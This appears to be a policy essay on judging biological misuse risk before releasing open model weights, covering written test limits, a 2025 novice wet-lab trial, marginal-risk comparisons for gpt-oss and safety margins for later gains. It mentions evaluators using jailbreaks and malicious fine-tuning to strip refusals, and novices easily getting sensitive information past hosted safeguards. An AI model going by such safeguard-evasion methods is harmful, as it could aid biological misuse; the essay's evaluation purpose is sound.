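OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss measured how well the model answered questions, not how much it would help a novice. Even after testing the right version of a model, a developer has to judge how closely test scores are related to real help. The best evidence comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, when novices worked in a real laboratory with models that already outscored virologists on written tests. The models helped much less than most experts had predicted.

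### What written tests measure and leave out

The simplest tests measure knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses more than 280 open-ended biology questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a score of 38% for people with PhDs or similar experience. By 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs, or roughly 61%. Other tests, such as ProtocolQA, measure troubleshooting. AISI also tests planning by having models write a full laboratory protocol, which a grading program marks out of ten. A mark below five means something essential is missing. To check the marks, AISI carried out some of the protocols in a laboratory.

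Laboratory work requires steady hands, an eye for whether cells look healthy, the right materials, and enough persistence to carry on after weeks of failure, none of which a written test requires. A test also gives the model a clear question, often in technical language, whereas a novice has to notice the problem and then describe it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

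Most tests cover only the design and production of a pathogen, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the publication that the operational side is less well understood. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent it had made, on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. A more effective release might have killed hundreds. Biology tests don't measure whether a model could help plan one.

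### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran for eight weeks. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

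Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Three of the five tasks formed a core series that served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

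| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The researchers had chosen completion of the core sequence as the main outcome in advance. Four people with models completed it, compared with five without, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

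The researchers designed the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would very likely have detected a very large effect, though. If models had made success five times as likely, about 25 of the 77 people with models would have finished instead of four.

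Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include no effect and a doubling. The pooled analysis also deserves less trust than a planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and it assumes that results on the easier tasks are evidence about the harder ones.

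The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people took successive steps and an early lead would carry over into later ones. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, which participants with models managed about six days sooner.

A moderate effect could still matter. Active Site points out that the chance of completing a sequence of tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. In a project with five independent tasks, raising the chance of success at each from 50% to 60% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 8%. But if someone cannot complete one task, such as obtaining a material, help with the other four will not let them finish the project.

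The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a stocked laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks, so the result doesn't show that any of them could have set up a laboratory or run a whole project. But they had only 156 hours and couldn't study at home, and 40% of those given models never uploaded an image to them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

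### Missing skill or bad advice

Some people took the trial as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge is what holds novices back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill, choosing the right pieces from a supplied set.

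Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the laboratory work may have been less of an obstacle than the original count suggested. The true success rate could be lower than 41%, since the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

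The models had often given wrong advice about this choice. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, even though this was expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Lack of practical skill is therefore only part of the explanation, and better models could remove the other part even if novices became no more skilful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

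That is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was far too small to settle the question. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's internal studies found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to models. To compare this with Hong and colleagues' result, we would need to know how many of those novices would have succeeded with the internet alone.

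The newer published evidence mostly concerns work at a computer, where models help much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

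AISI similarly found that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with models as without them. Transformer reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds and probabilities are different. If 20% of people would succeed without a model, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

### What an expert baseline means

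An expert baseline measures how hard a test is for specialists under test conditions. The PhD holders who scored 38% on AISI's questions can presumably still do their jobs, because at work they choose problems they know, consult colleagues and see the results of their experiments. A model that scores 61% answers those questions better than they do, but it still gets about four in ten wrong.

A novice would often miss those wrong answers, many of which a specialist would notice. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning complete DNA-assembly experiments, a failed plan typically looks complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see the mistake. This helps explain why a novice with an expert-level model doesn't become an expert. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests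 that had one, but models working alone often did better than novices using them.

A score below the expert baseline doesn't make a model harmless either. Someone with laboratory training might need help with only one unfamiliar step, and could correct a plan that is nearly right. On *BenchBench-Cloning*, GPT-6 Astra passed 27.0% of the protocol tasks, but solved 36 of the 50 when given ten attempts at each. A trained biologist has a fair chance of recognising the good attempt. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

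Tests can also underestimate a model by giving it too little feedback. In *ABC-Bench*, researchers had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot and showed it the error messages when the instructions failed to run. The model usually fixed an error in one round, and all three experiments then worked. It had done worse in simulation, perhaps because it didn't always check its work.

### How saturated tests lose their value

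Companies could once rule out biological risk partly by showing that their models did worse than experts on written tests. Luca Righetti, who helped run the 2025 trial, wrote for METR (2026) that models now beat experts on most of these tests. A test that nearly every new model does well on is saturated and can no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

Suppose a score above the expert baseline counts as an alarm, and on a saturated test this happens for 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. If the developer initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 5%, an alarm raises that estimate to only 5.5%. A score below the baseline would lower it to about 0.5%, but a leading model will hardly ever score that low. The test can still help to clear a weak model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a strong one is dangerous.

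Replacing saturated tests is expensive. Righetti puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests. Developers can rerun a written test cheaply on every new model, but this matters less when models beat the experts within months. GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% overall on *BenchBench-Cloning*, so that test is far from saturated, but it is so hard that a low score isn't enough to show that a model is safe.

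### Whether the tests overstate danger or miss it

Critics who think the tests overstate danger argue that having instructions is not the same as being able to carry them out. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn through an apprenticeship and many small failures. An article from the University of Cambridge accepts that AI may help with design but calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point". Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that even professional scientists say AI helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

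The 2025 trial supports the critics' view of novices using the models available then. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the result. The median forecast overall was that 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, and the median among virologists was 40%.

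Evaluators who worry that the tests miss danger reply that the trial's results depended on users' skill at drawing out the model's abilities as well as on the abilities themselves. Righetti notes that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that outsiders can take months to build good tools around a new one. He also stresses that the trial covered only novices doing laboratory work, and wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams. The post *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* goes further and treats Virology Capabilities Test scores as evidence that models already surpass virologists in tacit knowledge. That claim is too strong, because a written test can capture only practical knowledge that people can put into words.

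The critics have the stronger argument about what novices could do in 2025, but the evaluators have good reasons not to apply that result to trained attackers or later models. Even a clear result would leave the size of the risk uncertain. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are informed guesses, but they suggest that a fivefold increase in laboratory success might roughly double the risk.

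### Using this evidence for a weight release

A developer can apply a trial's result to its own weights only if the trial's models had similar refusals, tools and strength. If those models often refused, for example, finding no effect might only show that the refusals worked. Refusals are less of a concern in Hong and colleagues' trial, because the classifiers were off and the tasks were harmless enough that models had little reason to refuse. The tools are a weaker match, because participants mostly used ordinary chat models, whereas someone who downloads a model could connect it to specialist biology software or run it as an agent.

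The biggest problem with applying the trial to a new release is that the new model may be stronger than those tested. The trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and added GPT-5 for the last two weeks. It therefore gives some retrospective support to the release of gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged generally weaker than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning. It gives much less support to publishing a leading model in late 2026. AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, which suggests that the best open models had caught up with the trial's models by early 2026.

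Written tests can support releasing a weak model if a version that no longer refuses fails even basic questions. If it does well, the developer can't argue that the model lacks the knowledge, and needs evidence about what people can do with the model. Studies like Zhang and colleagues' show how much a model helps novices with written tasks. A laboratory trial of an equally strong model comes closest to measuring real help to an attacker, but a result like the one from 2025 would support only the claim that the model doesn't give novices a very large advantage in the laboratory.

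Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. A company with a hosted model could then strengthen its safeguards if a later trial found a problem. He says the proposal doesn't work for releases that nobody can reverse. An open-weight developer would need the trial before publishing, and setting up the 2025 trial took four people more than a year. But most of the costs are fixed, and Righetti writes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. A developer could therefore enter its unreleased model in a trial that others had already organised, and wait for the results before releasing the weights.

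## Comparing a release with models already available

Evidence about how much a model would help an attacker helps a developer estimate its absolute risk, which is the total risk from its capability regardless of what else is available. To judge the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds, the developer also has to know what attackers can already use.

### Where the marginal test comes from

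*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, describes a policy brief that invited people to compare open models with closed models or with older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method on that idea. An analyst following it takes six steps:

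1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence that open models increased it. They noted that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet, and two studies from early 2024 had found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to this information. That evidence is now old, and novices in later studies did much better on written biology tasks with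 models than with the internet alone. Using the same steps, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent.

The US government took up the idea the same year. President Biden had ordered a report on models with widely available weights in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, wrote it. NTIA received 332 public comments, and most of those that discussed the method favoured looking at marginal risk. NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of the report, counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from similar models with closed weights, exceeds the risk from other technology such as search engines, and adds to the risk from weights that are already public.

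NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as acknowledging that marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even if analysts could predict a model's performance perfectly. NTIA also expected that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released, when restricting it would do little good.

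President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code advising developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures before release. *Beyond the Binary*, written the same month, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish weights, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This is a serious problem for the marginal test because the least cautious developer then sets the baseline for the others. More recently, Tse and colleagues included a comparison with existing tools and models in their framework, but reported that most evaluations still don't do so systematically.

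### How the comparator changes the answer

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned its unreleased model to be as dangerous as possible, and the model scores 43 on a biology test. The figures below are also hypothetical scores on this test.

| What the developer compares its model with | Comparator's score | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with the internet and no AI model | 12 | 31 |
| A leading hosted model with its safeguards on | 18 | 25 |
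| The best existing open-weight model, as published | 31 | 12 |
| The same open-weight model after the same fine-tuning | 40 | 3 |

The same new model's lead ranges from 3 to 31 points, so a developer could truthfully report either a very large or a very small improvement.

A comparison with the internet measures roughly what AI adds in total. It is the right comparison for a laboratory trial testing whether models help novices at all, and it has the advantage of not changing when someone releases another model. But it exaggerates what a developer would prevent by withholding this model, since anyone with internet access can download the existing ones.

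Existing open-weight models are the closest substitutes, and published scores make them cheap to compare with. The trouble is that an attacker can retrain those models too, and will presumably use the best version he can get. If N is the new model's score after fine-tuning, E is the existing model's score after the same fine-tuning, and E₀ is the existing model's score as published, the lead that the developer measures is

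N − E₀ = (N − E) + (E − E₀).

Only N − E, here 3 points, comes from the new model. The other 9 points come from the tester working harder on one model than on the other. A developer could also make the opposite mistake and hide a real lead by testing its own model as published, refusals included, against altered copies of rival models.

### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals

Wallace and colleagues write that they gave more weight to the change in harmful capability relative to existing technology than OpenAI had in its earlier releases. They chose three Chinese models for the comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

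Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune any of the three rival models, or give them all the same tools as gpt-oss. They used jailbreaks to get past the rivals' refusals on Gryphon Free Response, and kept sampling until a model complied, so refusals there were less of a problem. But a jailbreak doesn't teach a model to search for biology papers or find mistakes in laboratory procedures, both of which OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to do. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst case for the other models.

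OpenAI also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted product apparently built on DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing added, to estimate how much better an open model might do with a browser and some extra work. This is a reasonable substitute for one part of the missing experiment. However, Perplexity designed the product for general research, not to be good at dangerous biology, and OpenAI inferred from public statements how it was built.

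The available comparisons differ in whether gpt-oss was fine-tuned. When Wallace and colleagues compared the models as published, with gpt-oss not browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests. When they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, it was generally the strongest, by a small amount. OpenAI describes this second comparison more favourably in the introduction to its model card, saying that on most evaluations at least one existing open model came near to matching the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Nobody ran the most important comparison, in which every model is fine-tuned.

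Fine-tuning the rival models too would probably not have weakened OpenAI's case. If it had raised their scores at all, gpt-oss's lead would have shrunk, so the unequal treatment would have made gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger than it was. The rivals may even have had more room to improve, since gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that most differences in the set-up should favour their own model, so a rival that still beats it is probably more capable.

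But this argument supports only the conclusion about marginal risk. It also implies that the open models already in circulation were more dangerous than OpenAI's charts suggest, by an amount OpenAI did not measure, and perhaps more dangerous than gpt-oss. The argument also assumes that OpenAI found most of what gpt-oss could do. If OpenAI's own training left much of that capability undiscovered, N and E₀ are both too low, and the two errors only partly cancel.

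Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of fine-tuning, ease of running the model and how often it makes things up as differences they did not count. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which at the same compression would take up about 530 gigabytes and need seven such chips. A well-funded group can easily rent seven chips, but someone working alone would gain a good deal from a model that matches Kimi K2's score on one.

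METR (2025) also gave the comparison little attention in its review, and none of its six most urgent recommendations was about how OpenAI treated the rival models.

### Why a hosted model is a different kind of comparator

Fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but OpenAI made the comparison with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, which nobody could buy. Customers got o3 with its refusals and whatever monitoring OpenAI ran, and they could lose their accounts. The lower scores therefore don't show that the release added nothing to what was already on the market.

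The unguarded o3 is a reasonable benchmark for absolute risk, but it greatly overstates what attackers already had, because it assumes they get past every safeguard every time. Suppose a project needs 20 dangerous questions answered, and each has a 5% chance of leading the host to close the account. The chance of getting through all 20 on one account is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The attacker can open a new account, but he then has to worry about who is watching, which he wouldn't if he ran gpt-oss on his own hardware.

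How much this difference matters depends on the host's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without examining its defences. In the study by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, nearly nine in ten novices had little trouble getting sensitive information from hosted models. If hosted safeguards are that weak, an open model of equal ability adds less risk than it seems to.

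Publishing weights may do harm even if hosted models already leak, because someone might fix a leak in a hosted model, but nobody can fix one once the weights are published.

### Small steps that add up

On the invented test, the best existing open model scores 40 after fine-tuning. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 54. Over the next two years, five developers each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, and each compares its model with the best one already available.

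| Release | Score after fine-tuning | Lead over the previous best | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | – | – |
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 15 |

Every developer can truthfully report that its release doesn't substantially advance the frontier, and a rule that allowed any lead of up to 5 points would permit all five releases. Yet anyone can now download a model past the threshold, and nobody can recall the copies.

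Wallace and colleagues caution that developers should also consider absolute risk, because otherwise a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or beyond "without any clear step change". Tse and colleagues, following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable by itself. They want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated gains call for a different threshold.

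Measurement error makes the problem worse. If two models each score about 30% on 52 questions, the number in TroubleshootingBench, and their scores are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 18 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 1,800 questions. Comparing the models question by question would help, but a finding of "no significant difference" on a small test is still weak evidence that they perform equally well. On 52 questions, even the full 15-point rise from 40 to 55 could fall within the margin of error.

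The obvious remedy is an absolute limit that rules out any release scoring 54 or above, whatever else is available. This stops the fifth developer, who may feel unfairly treated because its model added only 3 of the 15 points. The limit may also come too late if the fourth model's true score is a little higher than its measured one, or if people improve that model after its release. A developer could instead compare every release with the models available on one fixed date, so that the fifth release counts as an increase of 15 points.

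An absolute limit can also drift if its wording implies a comparison. OpenAI's definition of High requires "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices, which means help beyond what they could manage without the model. If that baseline came to include last year's open models, each release would make it harder for the next one to count as High. The limit stays fixed only if the baseline is a fixed set of tools.

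Tse and colleagues' framework has a related weakness. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier and much lighter testing for those well below it. If the best hosted models reach 80 on the invented test, an open model that scores 55 is well below the frontier but past the danger threshold. Its release would still be suspended under the framework for crossing a red line, but a developer that had done only the lighter testing might not find out that the model had crossed one.

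### If an equal model is already public

The best argument for relying on marginal risk anyway is that withholding a model does nothing about the ones already available. If an attacker can download an equally capable model today, a developer that keeps its own weights private prevents very little harm, and the public loses any benefit from the model.

I think this argument is sound when its premise is true, but that developers can establish the premise in fewer cases than they suggest.

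The existing model must be downloadable, because a model that a rival has only announced, or offers only through its own servers, is much less useful to an attacker. The existing model should also cost about the same to run and retrain as the new one.

The developer then has to fine-tune both models with the same effort and tools, and compare them on the tasks that matter most, including long ones. It should decide beforehand how large a lead it would accept, and show that the true lead is probably smaller. If the limit is 3 points and the measured lead is 1 point with a margin of error of 4, the true lead could be 5, so the developer hasn't shown that the lead is within the limit.

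Two models with the same score can also answer different questions correctly. Suppose each gets 40% of the questions right. If they get the same ones right, the second model adds nothing. If their successes are independent, an attacker who has both models and can tell which answer is right can get correct answers to 64% of the questions. If their successes never overlap, the figure is 80%. The developer can easily check what its model adds by counting the questions that its model gets right and the existing model gets wrong.

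The benefits of a release should be measured against the same comparator as the risks. NTIA defines marginal benefits in the same way as marginal risks, as what open weights add to what people already have. A developer that plays down the risk because an equal model exists can't claim credit for everything open models do for hospitals and researchers, because the existing model does much of that too. The case for release is strongest when the new model is no better than the existing one at dangerous biology but clearly better at something else, such as medical advice in a neglected language. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not a complete basis for release decisions because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risks or account for the downsides of not releasing.

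The argument is most uncomfortable when the model already public is past the danger threshold. NTIA wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Yet if the two models are equally dangerous, withholding the second would protect hardly anybody. It would avoid giving attackers a second set of strengths to draw on and giving the next developer another model to cite. A developer with large, well-documented benefits to offer could reasonably decide that these modest gains don't justify withholding. But a developer can't yet make that decision if it has only compared its own fine-tuned model with its rivals' published scores.

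## How much margin to leave for improvements after release

A developer that fine-tunes its own model and a rival's with equal effort learns how the two compare on the day of the test. But people may still be running the published weights years later, with tools and methods that didn't exist when the developer tested them. People will probably get more out of the same weights over time, so a model that scores safely below a danger threshold at release may not stay there.

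### How fixed weights become more useful

The easiest way to improve a released model is to add software around it. A search engine supplies facts that the weights lack, and agent software lets the model split up a long task, run programs and correct its mistakes. Someone who downloaded a model in 2025 can connect it to tools written in 2027 without retraining it.

Users can also give the model more computing, so that it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models across a range of computing budgets. On every test, newer models tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets, and on most tests they also scored higher at the largest budget. But once they had started solving tasks, newer models made better use of additional computing on some tests but not others. A developer therefore can't assume that extra computing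 will improve biology scores as much as it improves scores on another kind of task. When OpenAI used voting to choose among gpt-oss's answers to biology questions, for instance, the extra computing didn't raise the score.

New training data could add knowledge that the original developer left out. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. They thought this might mean attackers would gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two models may differ in other ways and an attacker might have specialist data that neither model has seen.

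A released model can also gain from other models. People can combine the weights of two models that share an ancestor, hoping to keep the strengths of both. They can also train an older model on a stronger model's answers. This does little for a model while it leads, but published weights rarely lead for long. Stronger models can also help with retraining. For instance, OpenAI used o3 to produce some of the examples it used to train gpt-oss to find laboratory errors.

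### Measuring gains in training compute

A gain on a maths test is hard to compare with one on a knowledge test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C is given a new technique, and a model without the technique would need a larger amount, C′, to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique helps as much on that test as training with five times the computing.

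Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from other researchers' published results.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Training it to use several tools, including a calculator | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
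| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times as high |
| Rating 100 candidate answers and keeping the best | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |
| Training it on a stronger model's answers | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the techniques. But most of the techniques in the review improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

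A developer needs the gain in points on its own test. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the conversion is

gain in points = s × log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain),

where s is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. If s is 8, a fivefold gain is worth 5.6 points and a twentyfold gain about 10.4. A developer can estimate s by giving the same biology test to smaller and larger models from one family.

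These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers tend to report tests on which their technique does well, and that a very large figure may only mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. The estimates are also out of date, because developers now build step-by-step reasoning and browsing into many models before release. A good test of such a model already captures those gains, so adding them again would count them twice.

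### What has happened to open-weight models after release

In the more recent *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues collected scores for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. People had trained most of these further after the original training run. For each level of original training compute, the researchers estimated a ceiling that 98% of the versions stayed below, then checked whether later versions exceeded it.

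If nothing had changed, about 2% of the later versions would have scored above the ceiling. On four of the six tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), the actual share was within two percentage points of that. The old ceilings also mostly held for another 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026. The main exception was a set of hard maths problems, where the ceiling kept rising, mostly for models with the most training compute.

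Further training improved the models most in maths and in following instructions. It added little on knowledge tests, because the original models already scored close to the ceiling. This is mildly reassuring about biological knowledge, since it suggests that people will struggle to retrain a model to know much more than it did at release. It is less reassuring about troubleshooting, which requires reasoning as well as knowledge.

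The study leaves out some of the gains that matter most here. Zhang, Jin and colleagues scored every version by the same standard procedure, which doesn't measure what people could do with search engines or new agent software. The common base models in their main dataset had at most 72 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open models of 2026. A 98% ceiling also excludes the best 2% of versions, which are the ones an attacker would want. One altered version of a small Llama model scored 83% on a reasoning test, while the next-best version of that model scored 36%. The researchers note that scores this unusual can come from training on the test questions, but they didn't investigate this one.

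Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much a named open-weight model's biology scores rose after its release. Casper and colleagues explain that such work is difficult because there are thousands of modified models, they vary widely, and new ones keep appearing. A developer could still supply some of the missing evidence with fairly little effort by retesting its last open model with this year's tools.

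### A working rule for the margin

A developer can combine these considerations into a rule for release:

measured score + measurement error + elicitation shortfall + expected later gain < danger threshold.

The elicitation shortfall is the extra points a more skilful or better-funded tester could have got from the model on the day of the test. The expected later gain comes from methods that become available afterwards, within a period the developer should state.

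On the invented test used to compare releases, the fine-tuned model scored 43 and danger began at 54. The gap of 11 points looks comfortable. But suppose the measurement error is 4 points, which is about right for a test of 590 questions. The developer thinks its testers missed 5 points, and it expects improvements in the first year to add another 6. The total is

43 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 58,

which is above the threshold, so the developer should not publish. With these allowances, the model would have to score below 39 to pass.

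### Why the allowances don't simply add up

The developer expects both the shortfall and the later gain to raise the score, so its best estimate of what people will get out of the model within a year is 43 + 5 + 6 = 54. This puts the model at the threshold before the developer has allowed for measurement error, which can go in either direction. Statisticians combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but using that method for all three allowances would be a mistake because two of them are expected increases. It would give √(4² + 5² + 6²), or about 8.8, for a total of 51.8, and the release would look safe.

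The shortfall and the later gain can also overlap. If the testers left out a specialist tool that people will later connect to the model, both allowances may include the same points. If 3 points are counted twice, the correct total is 55, which is still too high.

Techniques don't always add their full effect when people combine them. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish, though they had too little data to be sure. In one example they describe, researchers added six techniques in turn to a programming model. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six additions lowered it slightly. Improvements can also reinforce each other. For example, agent software may be almost useless until further training makes the model good enough at planning to use it. In that case, adding up the separate effects gives too low an estimate.

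The later gain is the hardest of the three to estimate. A developer can calculate the sampling error from the number of questions, and can learn about the shortfall by giving the model to a second team. If that team raises the score from 43 to 46, the first team missed at least 3 points. But the later gain depends on methods that nobody has invented yet and on how long people keep using the weights. If the developer can only narrow the gain to between 1 and 12 points, the total could be anywhere from 53 to 64. The decision then depends almost entirely on a forecast, which the developer should publish with the test scores.

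### What the frameworks say about margins

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers leave a "safety buffer" by taking protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. Under that policy, a model that succeeded 15% of the time on ten of 20 tasks and never on the rest would have met the threshold with an average success rate of only 7.5%.

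Setting the bar at 10% makes sense when users can try repeatedly. But the 10% and 50% figures aren't based on a forecast of how much models improve after release, so an open-weight developer can't use them to estimate how long the buffer would last. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has since replaced these rules.

In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, because the developer can't control where people run it and many more people can modify it. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer. Because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has modified, the margin has to cover what the most capable group likely to share its work could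 achieve.

The working rule shows why this argument is sound. If the same model were hosted, the developer could retest it regularly and add safeguards when a new technique raised its score. It could then reasonably leave out the 6 points for later gains, bringing the total to 43 + 4 + 5 = 52, below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues similarly think a smaller buffer may be enough when a developer can monitor use and step in. A publisher of open weights can do neither, so it needs the whole margin at release.

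Tse and colleagues don't give a number for the margin. They want developers to set it partly by judging how well society could withstand an attack, including whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. This is sensible, since a fixed number of points would mean different things on different tests. But a developer could then lower its threshold by a single point and claim to have followed the framework. Developers should at least have to publish the margin they chose and their reasons.

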